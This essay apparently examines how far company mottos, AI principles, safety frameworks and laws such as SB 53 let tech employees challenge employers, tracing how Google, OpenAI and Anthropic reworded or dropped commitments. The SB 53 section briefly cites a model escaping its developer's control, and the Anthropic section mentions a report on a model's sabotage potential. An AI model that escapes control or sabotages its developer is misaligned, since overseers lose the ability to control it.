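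Daniel Foley lost his job after warning the company that his new boss was under FBI investigation for embezzlement. He also argued that dismissing him for this violated public policy, but the court rejected that claim because his warning had served only the company's private interest.

The court tightened the test in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000). John Guz had worked for Bechtel, an engineering company, for more than twenty years when it closed his unit and laid him off. Bechtel's written policies allowed it to terminate employees at its option. They also promised poor performers a warning and a chance to improve, and described a ranking system for choosing whom to lay off. The court accepted that Guz might have contractual rights under these specific provisions, but found nothing in them to stop Bechtel from closing a unit. It also held that the duty of good faith, which the law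 adds to every contract, cannot override at-will employment.

A written policy is therefore most useful to an employee when it promises a specific procedure. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, a guide for employers, notes that a laid-off employee might recover damages by showing that the company would have kept them on if it had followed its own layoff rules.

Employers can usually withdraw such promises, though. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, also from 2000, the California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits. A fixed-term policy may be harder to end. ELInfonet's *California Court Rules Employer Had No Right to Eliminate Reduced Sales Quotas* describes a 2010 case in which insurance agents won the right to a trial over how long their employer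 had promised them lower sales targets.

By these standards the motto was a weak basis for a claim, because it promises no procedure and does not mention dismissal. The rule against retaliation in Google's code is a better candidate for an implied contract, because it specifically concerns how Google will treat employees. A jury applying it would have to decide whether the engineers had reported a possible breach of the code or the law, and whether Google dismissed them for that reason, but not whether working for the border agency was evil. The engineers would still have had trouble showing that Google dismissed them for reporting a breach, because its stated reason was data security.

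Google settled both this suit and the related labour case in March 2022, before any court had decided these questions. Dave and Love of Reuters reported that the parties did not disclose the terms. Whether "Don't be evil" is a binding promise therefore remains open, although the California cases suggest that it probably isn't.

### When a protest counts as concerted activity

The labour case depended more on what the engineers were protesting about than on what Google had promised. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees, with or without a union, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection" as employees. People who sign a joint letter about a military contract are clearly acting together. It is harder to show that their purpose qualifies, because their pay and hours probably do not depend on who the customer is.

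The leading case on criticism of a product is *NLRB v. Local 1229* (1953). During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. The US Supreme Court ruled that the station could dismiss them for disloyalty. The court was more generous in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), where it protected a newsletter that discussed the minimum wage, but it warned that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to be protected.

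A letter that argues only from the company's principles looks selfless, which may win over colleagues and the public. But under these rulings it has less legal protection, because labour law protects employees who are looking after their own interests. The signers would be safer if they also raised a workplace grievance, such as managers assigning engineers to military projects without telling them. The HoloLens signers at Microsoft made almost the same complaint.

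The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act, changed its position on the Google petition. In December 2020, its lawyers issued a complaint that treated only the dismissals of Berland and Spiers as illegal. Both engineers had opposed Google's hiring of a consultancy that advises companies on resisting unions, which is plainly a workplace issue. Brightmine's *NLRB Files Complaint Against Google for Illegally Spying On, Firing Employees* lists the hiring, the treatment of contractors and the work for the border agency among the practices that staff had protested. In May 2021, under a new administration, the agency wrote that Google had "arguably violated" the law by dismissing Rivers, Duke and Waldman too.

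Google denied wrongdoing, arguing that the employees had accessed files they should not have and had no right to dictate whom the company did business with. The trial began in August 2021. Berland settled separately in September, according to *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* (Eidelson, 2021). The hearings then stopped because of a dispute over whether the board could force Kent Walker, Google's legal chief, to testify.

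Masmoudi (2022) reported in *Today's News & Commentary* that the judge ordered Google to hand over more than 1,500 documents it had tried to keep privileged. Some concerned Project Vivian, Google's effort to counter activism among its staff. But the litigation was hard on the workers, and Spiers concluded that "there is no real recourse." The union that had brought the charge stopped paying for the workers' own lawyers in March 2021, according to Vice's *Google Settles With Four Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*, and Burgess said they were emotionally exhausted by the time they settled.

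After the settlement, a Google spokesperson told CNN that the company had "always supported our employees' right to speak about working conditions", as KTVZ reported. Employees already have that right by law, and the spokesperson did not mention a right to speak about customers. Because the case ended without a ruling, it set no precedent on whether the border petition was protected.

In a charge filed on 29 April 2024, lawyers for the Nimbus protesters described the protest as "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". The protesters had already complained about labour conditions as well as the contract. The sit-ins are a bigger obstacle to the charge than proving this connection. In 1939, the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Fansteel* that an employer could dismiss workers who had seized its factory, even though the employer had itself broken labour law. The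 Google protesters occupied much less space for much less time, so the comparison is debatable.

The board does not appear to have ruled on their charge. The NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), a page for what appears to be the same case, lists it as open and shows no action after the filing. But the agency's *Recent Charges and Petitions Filings* listed it as closed in May 2026. Neither page gives a reason for the closure or mentions a settlement.

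A charge against a rule that covered all employees got a quicker result. In August 2024, Walker told staff to "refrain from commenting on this case, both internally and externally", referring to the US government's antitrust suit against Google. The Alphabet Workers Union filed a charge that month, and NLRB's *Google* (2024) shows that Google agreed to a settlement in March 2025. The union's *Union Victory Against Google's Antitrust Gag Order* (2025) reports that the settlement protects employees' right to speak about the case. A court-ordered break-up could affect their jobs, so the case was much more closely related to their working conditions than a customer's use of the cloud was.

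Labour law doesn't protect supervisors, and a senior researcher who runs a team may count as one. It also doesn't cover purely personal complaints. In May 2026, the board upheld Apple's dismissal of a developer who had sent colleagues mass emails about her own problems with management (Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer’s Labor Law Charges* (2026)). Apple had relied on its business conduct policy.

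Engineers at SpaceX had a stronger case but lost access to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). SpaceX dismissed them after they circulated an open letter in 2022 complaining that the company did not live up to its stated values. The NLRB's regional director dropped their case in February 2026 because another agency had decided that SpaceX came under the law for railways and airlines. Proskauer's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit* quotes that agency's reasoning that space transport "includes air travel". The railway and airline law has no equivalent protection for collective action, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX*.

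### Discrimination and whistleblower claims

Some of the Nimbus protesters have made more progress with a discrimination claim. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects employees who oppose discrimination at work, and the protesters say they were objecting to Google's treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees as well as to its contract. They sued in April 2025. According to the federal court's summary in *Anderson v. Google LLC* (2025), Google argued that their conduct was too unreasonable and disruptive to be protected.

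In September 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman let the Title VII claim proceed because she needed more facts to decide that question. She dismissed only some of the state law claims, according to HR Dive, whose account is more detailed than Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025). The Bloomberg article reported simply that she dismissed them. She has not decided whether Google retaliated against anyone. If the protesters win, it will be because they opposed discrimination, not because Nimbus broke the AI Principles.

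California also has a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority over them at work. Google dismissed the researcher Satrajit Chatterjee in 2022 after he challenged its research on using AI to design chips. He invoked this section in his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023).

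A breach of company principles is not enough under section 1102.5, so the employee has to connect it to a law. Investor and consumer law can sometimes provide that connection, because a company that misdescribes its own conduct may be breaking the law.

### Puffery and deception

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about important facts, but they rarely succeed with broad statements of values, because courts treat these as puffery, meaning talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's ethics code, which he had publicly promoted. Shareholders argued that the code had misled them. In 2017, the federal appeals court that covers California rejected their claim. It called such codes aspirational because they express how a company wants people to behave,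 not how they do. The judges did not want every breach of a code to become securities fraud, especially since companies have to publish codes.

In 2021, however, the same court let investors sue Alphabet over a specific statement in its quarterly reports, though not over its general statements about privacy and security. Alphabet had said in the reports that its risks had not materially changed. Google had by then discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, exposed users' private data, and had kept this quiet. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case.

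A named prohibition falls somewhere between these examples. "We will not build weapons" is specific, but it is a statement about the future, and a company that later changes its mind has not necessarily lied. The company is at greater risk if it falsely claims to be complying with the prohibition, which employees are well placed to notice.

Consumer law works in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about whether it was tracking them. A breach of Google's motto "Don't be evil" could not be proved in the same way, because the motto is not a specific factual claim.

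A company's ethical claims can be specific enough to support a legal claim. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike's suppliers of mistreating factory workers, and Nike publicly defended its record. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike for false advertising. In 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled that Nike's statements were commercial speech, so the state's advertising laws could apply to them. The parties settled before a court decided whether the statements were false.

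In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as part of an inquiry begun that summer. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

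Subpoenas let the FTC compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which might include warnings from staff. They do not establish that either company deceived anyone. The FTC can also act against practices it considers unfair, even if the company has made no misleading claim, so the companies' published commitments may be a minor part of the inquiry.

Employees cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, but they can give the agency information. In California, section 1102.5 should protect an employee who reasonably believes that a safety claim is illegally deceptive and reports it to the FTC. It would not protect an employee who complains only that the company has become less idealistic.

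### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal bill

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes AI developers' published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework. In it, they must explain how they will assess whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards they will use, and how they will ensure their staff apply them. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

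The law narrowly defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might escape its developer's control.

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological weapons risks before release, and a member of the safety team discovers that managers skipped the test. Under SB 53, the developer may have broken the law, and she can report it to the attorney general. If the promise had appeared only in a list of principles, she might only have been able to ask for an explanation.

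SB 53's whistleblower section protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids retaliation against them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Contact with outside evaluators was an issue in OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

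Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to each person who makes one. The updates address a weakness in the review systems at Google and Microsoft, since neither company publicly commits to telling employees what became of their concerns.

Employees outside the safety team who report a breach of SB 53 can still rely on section 1102.5, because the breach violates state law. The whistleblower section of SB 53 matters most for safety staff who see a serious danger that no law yet prohibits.

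| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 | Federal bill introduced in May 2025 |
| Requires a public safety framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whom its own whistleblower rules protect | Safety staff | Nobody; the state's general law applies | Employees and contractors |
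| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers | Breaches of the law and public dangers, under the general law | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and serious dangers from AI |

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Legislators removed a whistleblower section from an earlier draft, but New York's general whistleblower law provides much of the missing protection. It covers any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

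The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced, would apply in every state and protect many more people than the whistleblower section of SB 53. It would let them report a company's failure to respond properly to a serious danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. But the bill would not require companies to publish any commitments, so an employee would be reporting a danger rather than a breach of published commitments.

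These laws would have done little for the employees who objected to Maven, Dragonfly or Nimbus, because their complaints were about customers and uses outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Developers also still write their own frameworks, so a company in California can replace a strict commitment with a weaker one, but it has to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

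## How companies remove or reword their value statements

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to explain material changes to their safety frameworks, but it does not cover mottos, principles or charters. Companies can usually change those without consulting anyone outside the company. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all done so since 2018, in several ways.

| Technique | Example | Old wording | New wording |
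|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a line | Google's code of conduct, 2018 | Opens with "Don't be evil" | Opens with "Google's values"; the motto stays in the last line |
| Reserving the right to revise | Google's AI Principles, by 2024 | "concrete standards" | "this list may evolve" |
| Deleting a prohibition | OpenAI's usage policy, 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Customers may not "develop or use weapons" |
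| Leaving only a balancing test | Google's AI Principles, 2025 | "we will not design or deploy AI in the following application areas" | Benefits must "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Shortening a mission | OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" |
| Turning a commitment into a recommendation | Anthropic's scaling policy, 2026 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
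| Issuing a new text beside the old one | OpenAI, 2026 | "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project" | "we need to collaborate with" governments and "other AGI efforts" |

### Moving the motto

Archived copies of Google's code of conduct show that "Don't be evil" was at the top of the preface on 21 April 2018 and gone from there by 4 May. Some news outlets wrongly reported that Google had deleted its motto. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s “Don’t Be Evil” No Longer Prefaces Code of Conduct* printed the old and new openings and pointed out that the last line, which contained the motto, had not changed. The revision reduced the uses of "evil" in the code from four to one. Cuthbertson (2018), in *Google quietly removes ‘don’t be evil’ preface from code of conduct*, was more accurate than most, writing that Google had "almost entirely removed" the phrase from the 6,313-word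 document.

Google did not explain the edit at the time. Thousands of employees had just quoted the motto in their letter against Project Maven, but no evidence has emerged that the protest caused the change. Search Engine Journal noticed that Google had also replaced "trust" with "respect" in the preface, and guessed that the Me Too movement was an influence.

When Google removed the motto from the preface, it also removed its explanation of what the motto covered. Google had written there that employees generally applied the words to how they served users, but that the motto was also about "doing the right thing more generally". A Maven protester could have quoted this to show that the motto applied to a military contract. The quotation would not have helped much, because Google defined the right thing narrowly. The motto had never got employees more than an answer from management, which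 is the weakest degree of standing, and they can still ask for an answer by quoting the last line.

### Google's AI Principles in February 2025

Google weakened the wording of its AI Principles before it deleted anything important from them. In 2018, it promised that the principles would "actively govern our research and product development". By May 2024, it wrote only that they "describe our commitment to developing technology responsibly", and it had added a warning that the list of exclusions might evolve. The DeepMind researchers who cited the principles that month were relying on a rule that Google had already said might change.

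On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. Its four entries fared differently:

- **Weapons.** The new principles do not mention them.
- **Surveillance.** The new principles do not mention this either. The closest replacement is a general promise to promote privacy and security.
- **International law and human rights.** Google had ruled out technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles in this area. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with those principles, and also with "user goals" and "social responsibility".
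- **Overall harm.** This entry was a balancing test, and Google kept the test. It now appears under the heading "Bold innovation".

Google's 2018 principles already included, in two places, a test of whether benefits outweigh harms. In 2025, Google kept that test but removed the exceptions to it. The principles now allow Google to build a weapon that it believes would do more good than harm, which the 2018 version prohibited.

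NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) contrasts the "clear and bold" old commitment on human rights with an "almost meaningless reference" in the new text. That praise is a little generous, since the old clause covered only technologies with an unlawful purpose. But an employee could at least try to show that a product broke it. Under the new text, an employee would have to show that Google's oversight was not "appropriate", which is much harder, particularly when an army's aims can count as "user goals".

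Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, gave three reasons for the update in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day:

1. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use.
2. Governments and international bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had published common frameworks that companies could follow.
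3. Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and democracies should lead. Companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

The first reason justifies updating the principles, but does not explain why a ban on weapons had become unsuitable. Widespread use of chatbots does not make a targeting system harder to recognise. The second would be a good reason to drop the ban if the common frameworks contained a similar ban. But the framework that Google names as the basis for its annual report, from the US standards agency NIST, is a method for managing risk and does not list forbidden uses. Only the third reason bears directly on weapons, and it is a serious one, since a company may reasonably conclude that refusing to help democratic armies makes the world more dangerous. But Hassabis and Manyika did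 not mention the weapons pledge, so they did not present this as the reason Google dropped it.

When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to the blog post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google left its original 2018 announcement online, with the prohibitions intact and a note at the top directing readers to the latest version. People can compare the two versions but have to find the differences themselves.

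On 19 February, Senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch asked Sundar Pichai for a fuller explanation in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025). They asked seven questions and set a deadline of 7 March. They wanted to know why Google had removed the limits and whether it was developing or had deployed any AI that could count as a weapon, break international norms on surveillance or cause overall harm. They also asked how Google would carry out its new promises about oversight and testing, and whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before developing AI that conflicted with the 2018 principles. The letter, unlike a subpoena, did not oblige Google to answer, and it is unclear whether the company replied.

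A "yes" to the last question would have given employees something close to a formal review, but their position weakened instead. Until February 2025, they had the second degree of standing. An employee could ask how a contract was compatible with the weapons clause, and managers who wanted to appear consistent had to explain why the clause didn't apply. Managers can now reply that they have weighed the benefits and risks, and the employee's best response is to ask for the details.

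Before Google removed the list, its internal reviewers could also reject a weapons project by pointing to it, without having to convince executives that the project's risks outweighed its benefits. Google (2026) reports that the updated principles still guide its work, so the reviewers still have a text to apply, but they can settle fewer cases by citing it.

Employees would now do better to quote the blog post than the principles. In the post, Hassabis and Manyika promised that Google's work would "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which is firmer than a promise of appropriate due diligence. They also kept the 2018 question of whether Google is doing custom work for a customer or selling widely available technology.

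### OpenAI's military rule and its mission

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy for customers prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept then reported that OpenAI had removed the phrase "military and warfare". The policy still barred customers from using OpenAI's services to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was helping to create with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

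The example supports OpenAI's case, because a ban on all military uses would arguably have excluded software that protects hospitals and power stations if the Pentagon was paying for it. But the old phrase was the easiest part of the policy for an employee to apply. If it had still been in force in February 2026, an employee who objected to OpenAI's Pentagon contract could have quoted it and would have had to prove only that the Pentagon is a military customer. Under the new policy, they had to show what the Pentagon would do with the models, which is classified.

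OpenAI changed its mission statement more gradually. US charities describe their mission in an annual tax filing, and Gioino (2026) compared OpenAI's filings in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Early versions mentioned helping the world build "safe AI technology". In the filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, states the mission in one short sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

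Most of the criticism was about the removal of the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argued that the boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety if their missions did not mention it. OpenAI replied that the words had changed "to serve the same goal" and that it planned to achieve the mission primarily by attempting to build safe AGI.

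OpenAI has a point, because the new sentence closely follows the mission in its 2018 Charter, which also leaves safety to later sentences. The word "safely" had been in the tax filings for only two years. But Ebrahim's concern became more pressing after the restructuring, because the company's directors must now consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. An employee who argues that a rushed release betrays the mission has to show that it would not benefit humanity, and managers can reply that people benefit from having the model sooner.

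The removal of the phrase about financial return attracted less attention, but may matter more to employees. It was the only part of the mission statement that directly addressed the conflict between OpenAI's purpose and its investors' interests. Former employees who opposed the restructuring could have quoted it as an admission that the two might conflict. Willison also found smaller cuts in earlier years, including the 2018 removal of a promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities".

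### A second set of principles

OpenAI took a different approach in April 2026, when it published "Our principles" and left the Charter online. The newer text omits the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments, international bodies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". An employee could quote this to argue for a delay, but it is a prediction, whereas the Charter clause is a commitment. OpenAI could also collaborate with another project while still competing with it.

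Altman also leaves out the Charter's statement that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. He keeps its concern about power, promising to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". He defends buying huge amounts of computing power and building data centres around the world as the result of a belief in "universal prosperity". This passage helps management more, because an employee who objects to OpenAI's spending is now arguing against one of its principles.

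In August 2026, OpenAI still had the full Charter on its website, including the clause about stepping aside for a safer project, and described it as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, accurately compared the Charter with the newer principles but went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

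It is unclear whether the Charter is still in force. OpenAI has not withdrawn it, and the terms agreed with California and Delaware, which both mention it, still apply. But neither the Charter nor "Our principles" mentions the other, so employees can't tell from either document which to follow when they differ. Managers can therefore use whichever suits them. They can cite the principle of adaptability if somebody quotes the stop-and-assist clause, and the Charter if a regulator asks about that clause.

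Altman does not explain why he left out the clause. Employees could cite his promise of transparency about changes to ask why, but it would entitle them to a justification at most. Any outside enforcement would still depend on the attorneys general and the older text.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic gave up a much more detailed commitment than Google or OpenAI, and explained the decision at much greater length. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is built around rules that require specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply safeguards called ASL-3, which included protection against criminals stealing the model.

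Anthropic described the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The company promised to pause training in certain circumstances if it had not yet put the required security in place. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and made the case for regulation to the US government.

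Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, are now recommendations. Anthropic will delay development to meet them only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its serious competitors have strong safeguards. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and regular reports on the risks of its models.

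Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in an accompanying post:

- Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
- The US government had shown little interest in safety rules that would bind every company.
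- No company could meet the highest security standard alone. The research organisation RAND had described it as "currently not possible".
- Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply, but that would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic's main argument, stated in the policy itself, is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. This is plausible, but it was just as true when Anthropic wrote the first version in 2023. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024 and made it the basis of the policy in 2026.

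The timing of the rewrite raises a further doubt. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had controlled the risks. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not reached this point, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The new policy has no such threshold, and its next one for AI research is a model that could compress two years of progress into one.

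It looks as if Anthropic changed the threshold because its model was approaching it, although a complete rewrite probably took longer than two weeks. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic also published a report on the same model's potential for sabotage, so it did much of the work that the old threshold would have required. It committed to writing more such reports.

In the rewrite, Anthropic improved its procedure for reporting breaches but reduced the number of things that count as a breach. Staff can now choose who receives a report, and at least one option is an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. They can also ask informally about a possible violation. In February 2026, Anthropic promised the complete risk reports to everyone with regular clearance. By July, according to a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees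 would see the complete reports, and others with regular clearance would see them with minimal redactions. Anthropic expects those who see the complete reports to speak up if the public version leaves out too much.

Suppose an engineer learns that Anthropic is training a model powerful enough that the old policy would have required protection from foreign governments, and that this protection is not ready. In 2025, she could have reported a breach, and Anthropic would have had to investigate. Under the new policy, she can still complain about a missing risk report or a lapse in the existing protections. But if she complains about the lack of stronger security, the investigator may correctly conclude that Anthropic only recommended it. She can still get a formal review, the third degree of standing, but for fewer complaints.

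She probably cannot rely on outside enforcement of the policy either. Anthropic meets its duties under SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The attorney general can act if Anthropic breaks that framework, but a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy lacks the same legal backing.

### The case for rewording

Companies wrote many of these texts for technology that has since changed. When Google published its AI Principles in 2018, it sold few products that could write software or hold a conversation. When Anthropic wrote its first scaling policy in 2023, its models were essentially chatbots, but by 2026 they could browse the web and carry out long tasks unaided. Early fears can also turn out to be wrong, and companies need to be able to revise rules that were mistaken. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, a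 language model from 2019, and calls this "a misplaced worry".

Bans can also cause problems. A ban that is too broad forbids harmless work, as OpenAI's military rule arguably did. A ban with severe consequences can tempt a company to avoid triggering it. Williams and Freund describe this problem in Anthropic's old policy. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. If it hadn't, the public would have underestimated the danger despite the strict rule.

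Williams and Freund set out three choices for a company in Anthropic's position. It could keep the promise and fall behind its competitors. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception when the time came, which would encourage it to understate the risks. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They were rather negative about the rewrite at first but came to prefer the third choice, because they thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments Anthropic would not follow.

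This defence depends on the company being open about the change, and the three companies differed in how open they were. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy, often with the changes marked, and its board has to approve them. Google published a new text and its reasons for the update, but did not mention what it had deleted. OpenAI put its shorter mission in a tax form, where an academic found it. Revising a rule openly may be better than quietly breaking it, but a quiet revision has some of the same faults as a quiet breach, because employees may go on believing that the rule still exists.

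Candour also doesn't repair the harm to people who relied on the promise. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust AI companies' safety promises at all. An employee who turned down another job because of the old policy cannot easily undo that decision.

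### How much can a revisable rule constrain?

A promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, because a company needs no promise to do what already suits it. Critics argue that a rule constrains a company very little if the company can drop it as soon as it becomes harder to follow. Google dropped its weapons pledge when military work had become more attractive and competitors were pursuing it. Anthropic gave up its broadest commitment before any situation required the company to act on it.

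The criticism is right about cases where the most money is at stake, but it doesn't account for those where less is at stake. Google's reviewers held back facial recognition and credit-scoring products while the 2018 principles were in place. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons. It activated them in May 2025 and still uses them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first. A rule that lasts a few years can change what a company builds in that time, even if the rule would not survive a serious threat to the business.

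Williams and Freund worry that the rule's removal will lead other developers, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, to weaken their own without adding the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. Employees at those companies would then lose a commitment because of another company's decision.

A company can still act cautiously after giving up a promise to do so. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause, and by July it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay would last six weeks and could be extended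 if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

The six-week delay is evidence against the cynical view that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because it would never hold back a model. The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than its argument about competition would suggest. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news and that it was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. But delaying a release for six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training until security improves, which Anthropic had once promised to do in some circumstances.

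Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing to do so in November. On 2 December, it still listed the July version of its policy as current (Anthropic, 2026). Under that version, an employee who thinks six weeks is too short can ask for a longer delay but cannot report the release as a breach unless one of the policy's narrow conditions for a delay applies.

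## Google staff after the weapons pledge was withdrawn

Google offers the closest thing to a before-and-after test of how much a specific published ban helps employees challenge management. Until February 2025, employees could check a contract against the weapons clause in Google's AI Principles. Google then removed the clause, and fourteen months later it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work on terms that allow any lawful use. The comparison is rough because the job market, Google's competitors and the US government had also changed.

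Google DeepMind employees in London responded by organising. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) attributes their union drive to "widespread concerns" about Google's decision in 2025 to abandon its commitments on weapons and surveillance, though the union has an interest in that explanation. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) attributes much of the drive to concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology. Both accounts may be right. Employees had opposed Google's contract with Israel for more than three years while the pledge was in force, and the pledge's removal suggested that Google was moving further from their position.

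Google's military work kept growing. According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, the Pentagon launched a Gemini-based platform for all its personnel in December 2025, and Google added AI agents for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings in March 2026. Managers had told DeepMind staff in January to expect more such agreements.

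### A petition, a letter and a contract

In late February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop the limits in its contract, research scientist Alex Turner asked in a DeepMind discussion channel how staff could make sure that "our AI Principles hold firm" against this kind of pressure. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. But the principles no longer contained a rule on weapons, and Turner soon began appealing to a person rather than to the principles.

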